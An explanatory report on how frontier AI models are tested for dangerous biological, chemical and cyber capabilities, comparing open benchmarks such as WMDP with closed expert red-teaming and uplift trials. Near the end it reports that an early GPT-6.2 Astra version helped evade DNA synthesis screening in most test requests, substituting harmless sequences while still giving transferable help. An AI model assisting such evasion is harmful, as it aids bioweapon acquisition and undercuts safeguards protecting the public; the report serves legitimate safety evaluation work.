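# Open benchmarks and closed red-team evaluations for detecting dual-use capability in frontier AI models

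## What dual-use testing looks for, and how open and closed tests differ

Dual-use testing examines an AI model, usually before its release, for dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that serve legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. A model that can explain why a cell culture keeps dying is useful in a hospital laboratory, but part of the same knowledge would help someone trying to grow a pathogen. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, test mainly for capabilities relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

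Within CBRN, biology gets most of the attention. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for testing its models, prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the worst biological outcomes are more severe. It leaves nuclear weapons for further research because the expertise needed to build a working one is classified and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

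A model's ability to repeat dangerous information is weak evidence of risk, because libraries and search engines already hold a good deal of it. Uplift matters more. It is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available tools, such as web search. Measured uplift depends on which tools are used for comparison. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were in wide use. If it instead compared each new model with the previous one, small gains could accumulate over many models without any single model looking dangerous.

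Developers test before release because the results determine which protections a model needs, and those protections take time to build. The need is greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer of such a model cannot recall it or monitor how it is used. Developers now also have legal reasons to test. The European Union's Code of Practice, one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires them to evaluate their models for each serious risk they identify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies as examples of such evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have covered new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025,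 with enforcement from August 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to that code and to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A test result is of little use until someone has said how they will respond to it. Many developers have therefore published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they will require stronger safeguards. Zhang found twelve developers with published safety policies in April 2026, and nearly all such policies set thresholds for CBRN and cyber. OpenAI's thresholds are a good example, partly because the company has recently had to act on them.

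OpenAI defines two levels of capability in each area. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, and the help must go meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, which spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the whole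 engineering or synthesis of a threat without human involvement.

In cyber, High means that the model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a stated goal.

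A High rating bars OpenAI from releasing the model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and requires tighter security during development. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level, the framework requires it to halt further development.

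OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that in July 2025 the company decided to treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the matching safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, disclosed that parts of its development and release had been delayed over several weeks, and judged the strengthened safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The rating therefore delayed Astra and restricted who could use its strongest cyber functions, but did not prevent its release.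 EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also Critical for cyber, and High for biology and chemistry.

### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

An open benchmark is a fixed set of published questions with known answers, graded automatically. LAB-Bench, one of those that Zhang describes, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on ordinary biological research, including interpreting figures and handling DNA sequences. A question about a figure might show a graph of an enzyme's activity at several temperatures and offer four interpretations. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. If every question had four options, blind guessing would score about 25%, so only the part of a score above 25% would be evidence of knowledge.

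Publishing a question about a crucial step in making a weapon, along with its correct answer, would create an information hazard (true information whose spread could enable harm). Open benchmarks avoid this by using proxy questions, which test knowledge close to the dangerous part. The WMDP benchmark consists of such questions.

In a closed red-team evaluation, domain experts privately probe a model for dangerous help, following whatever weaknesses they suspect, and judge its answers. In a harmless version, a professional brewer might tell the model that a fermentation has stalled, read the advice, describe what happened next and ask about anything vague. The brewer would then grade the model, perhaps on a written scale, by judging whether the advice would have rescued the batch and whether a beginner could have followed it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier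 AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, adds that red-teamers usually play a particular adversary. The result therefore depends on who the testers are and what resources they have, as Zhang also notes.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group who do not. In the Frontier Model Forum's outline, the control group has only web search, and both groups attempt the same laboratory steps. Suppose eighty people with no laboratory training try to grow baker's yeast to a set density within a week, forty with a model and forty without. An instrument measures each culture. If twenty people succeed with the model and ten without it, the uplift is 25 percentage points, or a doubling. Two successes against one would also be a doubling, so a ratio should be reported with the underlying counts. The same caution applies to a March 2026 trial that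 Zhang cites, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. That trial tested knowledge, not whether people could carry out the laboratory work.

### Secrecy and grading are separate choices

The usual contrast between open benchmarks and closed red-team evaluations combines two separate decisions. Testers decide whether to publish a test's content or keep it secret, and whether a program or an expert will grade the answers. Either form of grading can be used with published or secret content.

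Secret questions with automatic grading are a regular part of current practice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of one such test, Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. Because the reply is a number and the true outcome is on record, a program can do the scoring. (Twenty-one results is a small set, and luck on two or three of them could shift the score noticeably.)

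One cyber benchmark has both an open and a closed version. Astra scored 100% on the open one, ExploitBench, on which models write exploits for known flaws. A perfect score is a sign of saturation, which means that leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI was worried about a different problem, contamination, which means that material from the test may have reached the model during training. It therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Because these flaws were already public, OpenAI was relying on how recent they were and on keeping the test private.

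In the classic closed exercise, experts grade secret material. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, had its virologists question unreleased versions of the model by hand. The remaining combination, public questions graded by people, seems to be the least common, though the Frontier Model Forum mentions manually scored benchmarks.

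| | A program grades | Experts grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Public content** | Open benchmark, such as LAB-Bench's multiple-choice biology questions | Published essay questions that biologists mark by hand |
| **Secret content** | Bio-Probe's 21 unpublished results; OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench | Closed red-team evaluation, such as SecureBio's manual questioning of GPT-6.2 Astra |

Uplift trials sit outside the table because they measure people, and their tasks could come from any of the four cells.

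Treating secrecy and grading method as separate choices makes it easier to see where a fault comes from. Expert grading makes a closed exercise slow and expensive, since a program scores a secret question set as quickly as a public one. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking the work, whether experts or a program did the grading.

### Elicitation, tacit knowledge and ruling out

Whatever the test's format, the score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A model with safety training may decline a question that it could answer, and a tester who counts the refusal as ignorance will underestimate the model. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, at their strongest settings and with the best supporting software it has. SecureBio likewise tested one version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological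 safeguards, and left refused answers out of its knowledge scores. Those scores measure what the model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary user would get from it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) bases how much effort testers should put into elicitation on what a realistic adversary could manage. It also warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones. For that reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world.

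Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, is harder to test. It includes skills learned only by doing, such as recognising a healthy culture at a glance. It matters for the thresholds because a novice with good instructions may still fail without it. OpenAI's example of the High level in biology is help that resembles a conversation with a specialist, is hard to find on the open internet or in manuals, and lets the user troubleshoot successfully. Some of this know-how can be put into words. PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test about practical problems in their own laboratories, and SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% correctly, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. But no written test can measure whether a beginner could carry out the model's advice.

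Developers often want to use a test to rule out a capability, which means concluding that a model is below a capability threshold. The argument usually depends on a bottleneck, an ability that experts identify as necessary for the harm, such as skilled laboratory work. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert, the testers infer that the bottleneck remains. Frontier Model Forum says this inference assumes that people well short of expert skill do not pose an unacceptable risk, and that the experts chose the right bottleneck. The inference also requires thorough elicitation, because a capable model can score poorly if it is badly prompted.

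Experts disagree about which conclusions tests can support. OpenAI holds that certain evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that it has. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, said nearly the reverse to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. Zhang quotes him as saying that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but "cannot show that it is safe". Much of this conflict arises because tests measure different things. A proxy question measures one ingredient of a harmful act, so a high score proves little about whether the model could carry out the whole act. By contrast, when Astra broke into a hardened browser during OpenAI's expert-led assessments, it did what the testers feared. Krueger's doubt about negative results is harder to answer, because nobody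 can be certain that the testers drew out everything the model could do.

The doubt grows as models improve. Zhang recounts that, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. In such cases, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold without direct evidence that it was.

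Supporters of three approaches disagree about how to gather better evidence. Supporters of open benchmarks want tests that anyone can rerun on any model. Those who favour closed testing by experts reply that the most important details should not be published. Advocates of uplift trials would rather measure what people achieve with a model than what it can answer. The three groups disagree about how much leaving out sensitive details weakens a test, and whether a model's score on an open test predicts its result in a closed one. They also disagree about whether questions that may have leaked are a worse threat to a result than methods outsiders cannot inspect, and how much time and money the stronger evidence is worth.

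## The case for open question-and-answer benchmarks

The case for open benchmarks began as a complaint about private tests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that companies were testing for dangerous capabilities with private exercises that each covered a few specific routes to harm. An exercise might check whether a model could guide someone through the whole process of making a biological weapon, but a model that failed it could still help an attacker who took a different route. Because other researchers could not see the exercises, they could not correct them, extend them or use them to test new safeguards.

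Anyone can run an open benchmark on any model they have access to, without the developer's help. This matters because some developers don't report whether they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI of what eight AI companies had reported about biological risk, found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any biological tests. When a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it themselves. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, includes a result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which answered 83.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

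Scores on a fixed set of questions can also be compared across companies and years. In 2024 Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, scored 64.7% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Two years later Meta reported that Code World Model, a fairly small programming model that anyone can download, scored 64.6%. Two private red-team reports could not be compared this way, because their experts, questions and grading would all have differed. Ho and Berg call benchmarks the only type of biological evaluation that is easy to compare numerically over time and between companies. They add that readers can usually look at sample questions and judge what a score measures. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

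Other researchers can also build on an open test. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly to encourage work on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Their method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it steady on ordinary text. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, where blind guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the method had erased ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind. Anyone with a rival method can repeat these measurements and see whether it does better.

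The complaint that evaluations are too narrow is weaker now than it was in 2024. Ho and Berg counted ten different biological evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 alone. But outsiders can rerun few of the private evaluations, so the complaint about access still holds.

### How Li and colleagues built WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions written by academics and technical consultants in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They first drew up a threat model for each field, describing how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack. The cyber threat model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and preparing a way to exploit it, launching the attack, and keeping control afterwards. They put about 60% of the cyber questions in the second stage because they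 thought it was often the hardest for attackers and offered AI a lot of room to help. The biological threat model runs from choosing a threat, through repeated design, construction and testing, to release, and the chemical one runs from obtaining materials to deployment.

Li and colleagues then sorted knowledge into three colour-coded levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Red is knowledge that someone could use directly to build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. All of WMDP's questions are yellow. The researchers assume that a model with little yellow knowledge is unlikely to have much red knowledge, and testers can measure yellow knowledge without anyone publishing red material.

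The proxy questions relate to the dangerous knowledge in three ways:

- **Precursors** cover what someone would need to learn first. Published research on enhancing existing pathogens, for instance, comes before the development of new ones.
- **Neighbours** cover the same topic but stop short of the sensitive part. Questions about chemical synthesis range from harmless to very dangerous, so the authors collected some from near the boundary.
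- **Components** cover one part of a larger whole. A cyberweapon has several working parts, and a question can deal with one of them alone.

Some of these relationships support stronger conclusions than others. A model that lacks a precursor will probably struggle with whatever depends on it, but a model that knows every component may still be unable to put them together. Neighbouring topics are only correlated, presumably because the same papers and textbooks tend to cover both. A developer who removed one topic from the training data and left the other would break that correlation.

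At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question for quality. In a separate screen for sensitive content, the team immediately dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive under their own view of the risks. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the set against US export controls, including the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology. The biology screening removed 122 questions, which the team kept private and later used to check how well WMDP works as a proxy.

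Published question counts for WMDP differ because the set changed soon after its release. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the current one has 3,668.

| | First release (March 2024) | Revised release (April 23, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Cyber | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| **Total** | **4,157** | **3,668** |

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project, gives the reasons in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the notes that accompany the dataset. The team removed some cyber questions because they were too long to run conveniently in batches, and some biology questions because they had too little dual-use potential. The counts fit that explanation. Questions that require reading program code make up 207 of the 238 lost from cyber. In biology, 117 of the 247 lost were about viral vectors, which have important uses in gene therapy. The notes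 don't specifically explain why four chemistry questions were lost. Anyone quoting a score from the first few weeks should therefore check which version it refers to.

The revision is some evidence for openness. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out the weak biology questions. A few weeks earlier, Timothée Chauvin, a user of the dataset, had found a fault in how the cyber section shuffled its answer options. Far fewer people look for such mistakes in a private test.

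### LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful assistants to biologists, not to study misuse. Companies also use it in risk assessments because a model that can debug an experiment for a biologist might do the same for an attacker.

One part of it, ProtocolQA, starts from published laboratory procedures. The question writers change or delete a step, describe the disappointing result and ask what would fix it. In a baking version, the recipe might leave out the yeast, the dough would fail to rise, and the model would choose among four corrections. Ho and Berg object that planted errors may not resemble the errors people make at the bench, and that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. The second objection seems more serious for a test of uplift, because a control group with a search engine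 could find the same procedure.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that published procedures do not solve. Its questions describe experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image, and SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to find online. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others, with no partial credit. For a question with five statements, at least one of them true, there are 31 possible answers, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time. The expert baseline is low even though the virologists who set it had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities.

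Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about biological risk than the other two. They think many of WMDP's questions read like a science quiz, possibly because the benchmark was built for unlearning research and does not focus on practical laboratory work. Their preference makes sense for the threat that most company policies describe, a novice who has instructions but cannot get the experiment to work.

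The Virology Capabilities Test is the better test, but it is less open. Meta classes it as private, unlike WMDP and LAB-Bench. Several companies have run it, so their scores can be compared, but not everyone can rerun it. Higher quality also costs more. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Both cost roughly $1,200 a question, while WMDP cost just over $200,000 in total, or about $55 a question.

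### What low and high scores are evidence of

Supporters do not claim that an open benchmark can show a model to be dangerous. Li and colleagues, like OpenAI, read low and high scores differently. A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires. Ho and Berg reach the same conclusion about biological benchmarks in general.

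A hypothetical example shows why a low score is more informative than a high one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models, or 10%, could help someone cause serious harm. Of these, 95 score high, because the harm requires the knowledge in the test. Of the 900 harmless models, 540 also score high, because the knowledge alone is not enough to cause harm. Dangerous models then make up 5 of the 365 low scorers (1.4%) and 95 of the 635 high scorers (15%). A low score therefore cuts the chance that a model is dangerous to about a seventh of the original 10%, while a high score raises it by only half.

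A low score is much less reassuring if many dangerous models also score low. If poor elicitation caused 30 of the 100 dangerous models to score low, 7.7% of low scorers would be dangerous, not much lower than the 10% among all models.

A benchmark can understate a model's knowledge in several ways, some of them mundane. The standard instructions for the Virology Capabilities Test show models an answer format that contains a dollar sign. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that some models copied the sign into their answers, and that the grading program would have counted those answers as missing. The company corrected for this, but a tester who did not notice the problem would have mistaken it for a lack of knowledge.

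Tools can also supply information that a model does not remember. LitQA, another part of LAB-Bench, asks for facts that usually appear in a single scientific paper. When Meta gave its models a tool for searching the relevant papers, their scores rose sharply, and LitQA was the only LAB-Bench task on which models outperformed human experts. A low score without tools is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do with them.

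An open-weight model's low score may not last. After a model had unlearned cyber knowledge, Li and colleagues trained it on text about hacking, and its WMDP score recovered. They recommend unlearning for models that stay on a company's own servers, where users cannot freely retrain them.

Despite these weaknesses, low scores were useful while models still got them. According to METR, companies could until recently point to models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out risk. That ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Low scores may still help rule out risk, but few leading models now get them. Saturation also makes high scores weaker evidence of danger. If 855 of the 900 harmless models in the example scored high, 10% of high scorers would be dangerous, and testers would learn nothing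 new from a high score.

The claim that high scores are ambiguous has held up well. A model may have memorised an answer from a paper in its training data, or know the answer but refuse to give it to users. It may also give good advice that a beginner cannot carry out. The best evidence on the last point is a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, described in METR's essay. The trial gave some of its 153 novices access to AI models that had beaten experts on written tests. The models seemed to help with individual steps, but they did not significantly increase the number of people who completed the core laboratory tasks. The essay's author, who helped run the trial, warns that it may have underestimated the models because many participants may have been slow to learn to use them well.

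A high score on an open benchmark is a reason to run a harder test, and perhaps to take precautions until the result is in. Li and colleagues expect critics to say that equipment and materials are the real obstacle to making a biological weapon. They reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may shrink that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. Ho and Berg think that when models beat experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, this lends special credibility to the worry that they could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, because the questions are difficult and practical. They did not find strong evidence in 2025 that models could do this, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 once the company could no longer clearly rule out the risk.

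### Two uses in 2026: Code World Model and Beam

Meta and Reflection AI both used open benchmarks this year to help decide whether to release a model's weights. Meta compared Code World Model with three open models from 2025: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Reflection AI compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with twelve others. Both companies ran two more SecureBio tests, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which have the same format as the virology test.

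| Correct answers (%) | Code World Model | Best of Meta's three comparison models | Beam | Best model in Reflection AI's comparison | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | – | – | – |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 78.2 | – |
| WMDP cyber | 63.6 | 70.5 | – | – | – |
| Virology, text-only questions | 23.8 | 40.7 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 21–22 |
| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 33 |
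| Human pathogens | 31.2 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) | 31 |

Comparisons between the two halves of the table need some care because Meta used 101 virology questions and Reflection AI used 107 from a later release.

Meta concluded that Code World Model was at or below the level of models already in circulation and would add no new serious risk, and it released the weights. It acknowledges that its biological tests cover knowledge and experimental design but not other abilities that could matter in practice, and that it excluded tasks with images. It also acknowledges that it did not try retraining the model to bring out harmful abilities, because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption looks weak for a model with open weights, because one capable person could retrain it and share the result with people who lack that skill.

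Beam's results are harder to interpret. It ranked first of the thirteen models on human pathogens, scoring about twice as high as the experts, but the top five models were within a percentage point of one another. In virology it tied for third. Reflection AI cautions that the virology test does not measure whether a model would help with harm, whether laboratory work would succeed or whether users would do better with the model's help. Reflection AI tested refusals separately, and Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biological requests.

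Beam's chemistry score of 62.4% stands out because it is lower than that of Code World Model, a far smaller model, and lower than GPT-4's from 2024. Reflection AI takes this as a sign that Beam has limited knowledge of the kind WMDP tests, but the scoring method is at least as likely an explanation. Reflection AI followed WMDP's original procedure, in which the model writes nothing and a program checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Meta let its models write at length before they answered. Beam's developer trained it to reason through problems first, so it may do much worse when it has to answer immediately. The original procedure keeps Beam's score comparable with those from 2024, but it may understate the model's knowledge, in which case the low score should not reassure anyone.

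Reflection AI also ran a small study that gives some idea of how far Beam's high biology scores translate into help for novices. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival open model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are consistent with that, but the study could not measure uplift because nobody worked without a model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory either.

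Both companies argued that comparable models were already available, so one more would change little. Neither could have argued from the virology scores that its model was safely below expert level. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", which it defines relative to similar open-weight models. Such comparisons depend on measuring many companies' models in the same way, so open benchmarks suit them well.

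The weakness of judging a model against other models is that the standard changes as newer models come out. The best virology score among Meta's comparison models was 40.7%, and Beam would have scored well above that. In Reflection AI's newer group, the best score was 56.4%, and Beam was one of several models near the top. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

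## The case for closed testing by experts

Reflection AI could use open benchmarks to rank Beam against rival models, but not to find out whether Beam would explain the most dangerous step in making a weapon. An expert can test that by asking Beam about the step in private.

The expert can then ask follow-up questions. Suppose a model writes a ten-step yoghurt recipe for a beginner and gets nine steps right, but has the beginner add the live culture while the milk is nearly boiling. A program that counts correct steps would award 90%, but a dairy scientist would see that the heat kills the culture and leaves the beginner with warm milk. The scientist might then tell the model that the milk has not set and ask for a diagnosis. A patient beginner could still succeed if the model finds its own mistake, but the nine correct steps are of little use if it blames the brand of milk.

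Experts can also judge whether a whole plan would work, which depends heavily on its weakest stage. A plan might have five stages that must all succeed, four with a 95% chance of success each and one with a 5% chance. The average across the stages is 77%, but the whole plan has only about a 4% chance of working (0.95⁴ × 0.05). A benchmark score averages over separate questions, so it can't reveal that gap. An expert can identify the weak stage, ask the model about it and see whether the odds improve.

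### The steps of a closed exercise

Testers start with a threat model, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, OpenAI says it asks specialists to identify the main bottlenecks to developing a weapon. It then considers how these differ for lone attackers, organised groups, state programmes, insiders and AI agents acting alone. For instance, a lone attacker may lack laboratory skill, while a state programme already has skilled staff and may mostly want speed or new ideas.

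Zhang argues that testers should write these assumptions down before they begin, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial. Zhang's attacker profile covers technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a profile, a finding that the model "gave little help" could mean little help to a hobbyist over a weekend or to a funded laboratory over two years.

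The threat model also sets out the stages of the attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study by Amazon and CBRN specialists at Nemesys Insights. In its chemical and biological scenarios, participants receive an agent and a target and must plan how to obtain materials, produce, weaponize and deploy the agent, and protect themselves while getting past defences. The study includes only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties.

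These stages determine which experts the testers need. A virologist can say whether a culture would grow but may not know whether the police would notice the purchases. Gupta and colleagues therefore recruited separate panels of technical and operational experts.

The experts also need a version of the model that will answer their questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions. Some had all the safeguards of the public release, one had its biological content filters switched off, and one had neither the filters nor the training to refuse biological requests. By comparing them, SecureBio could distinguish the model's underlying capability from the effect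 of its safeguards.

A model without safeguards needs to be tested in a secure setting, and the transcripts need to be kept secure too. If the model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, the transcripts could be more dangerous than the questions, because they would contain its best answers. In one exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI kept all details within the testing group.

SecureBio's virologists probed what the model versions knew about dual-use topics and how willing they were to answer high-risk questions.

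Free conversation is hard to compare across experts, so testers also use a written scoring guide. In Gupta and colleagues' study, technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage of a plan on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated the chance that security forces would stop the attacker at that stage. Both panels then estimated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and to cause mass casualties. The graders did not know which plans a model had helped to write. The standard for the quality of a model's instructions was a teacher with a relevant PhD and experience explaining technical subjects to beginners.

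Gupta and colleagues published only a shortened sample of their guide. There is good reason to keep a full guide private, because a detailed description of a perfect answer reveals most of the answer.

Finally, the experts write a verdict that a company can act on, though the public usually sees less of it. OpenAI's full report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards informed its Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on release, while the public summary left out details that might help attackers.

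### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biological tests into those for the High level, those for the Critical level, and further tests labeled informational. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, found slightly worse results than before on the High-level tests and a small net improvement on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol High. The small decline on the High-level tests could hardly have changed this rating, because the company's leading models had been at this level since 2025. OpenAI still had to determine whether Astra had reached Critical, which required evidence about new threats and unsupervised laboratory work.

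OpenAI tried out a new exercise on the first of these. According to the card, which Turner quotes, the company invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version without safeguards in a secure setting. The experts tried to get the model to reveal sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is still looking for a dangerous idea. They concluded that the model was weak at this and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

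Keeping the experts' own ideas out of the prompts makes sense for testing whether a model can supply ideas, because otherwise nobody could have told whether a dangerous idea came from the model or the expert. Only experts of this rank could be trusted to recognise a dangerous new idea, because there is no answer key for a threat that nobody has thought of. But the exercise addressed only part of the Critical threshold, because an expert attacker might already have an idea and need help carrying it out. Short prompts are also weak elicitation, so the verdict is much better evidence of what the model produces with little prompting than of what a determined specialist could get from it.

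OpenAI also tested creativity on harmless problems. In its internal test EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent and build new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is or what an enzyme does. Part of the grade measures how well the method predicts results the model has not seen, and a separate part measures how novel the method is. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. That is plausible, but finding a good new way to predict protein stability is very different from creating a new threat. The pandemic experts examined the dangerous ability directly, though in only one exercise.

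Sequitur Research ran a laboratory simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without guidance once a run had started. This test is close to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition that concerns unaided laboratory work.

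OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be worrying. Without a threshold, even a very good performance would not by itself trigger stronger safeguards, although it would provide a baseline for later models. A threshold would be hard to set. The simulated facility was advanced and well equipped, so success there would be weak evidence of what a novice could do in a garage. The simulation may also leave out common laboratory problems such as contaminated samples and faulty equipment.

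SecureBio's outside assessment took 18 days. SecureBio received the model on October 26, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before the release. OpenAI offered advice on elicitation, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test and did slightly better on human pathogens, but it did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of very specialised knowledge. Its virology score was about the same on a revised version of the virology test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, so quirks in the original questions probably do not explain the high score.

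It also tested the version without safeguards on longer tasks. In ReproBAIT, the model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. It scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, and in some cases beat the published results. In another task, SecureBio measured whether the model could get around the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. The model scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

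The assessment's most important finding also came from the screening test. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in it with the biological filters off, because their training alone made them refuse. The first pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, also tested with the filters off, refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio judged that this help could still be applied to dangerous sequences. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

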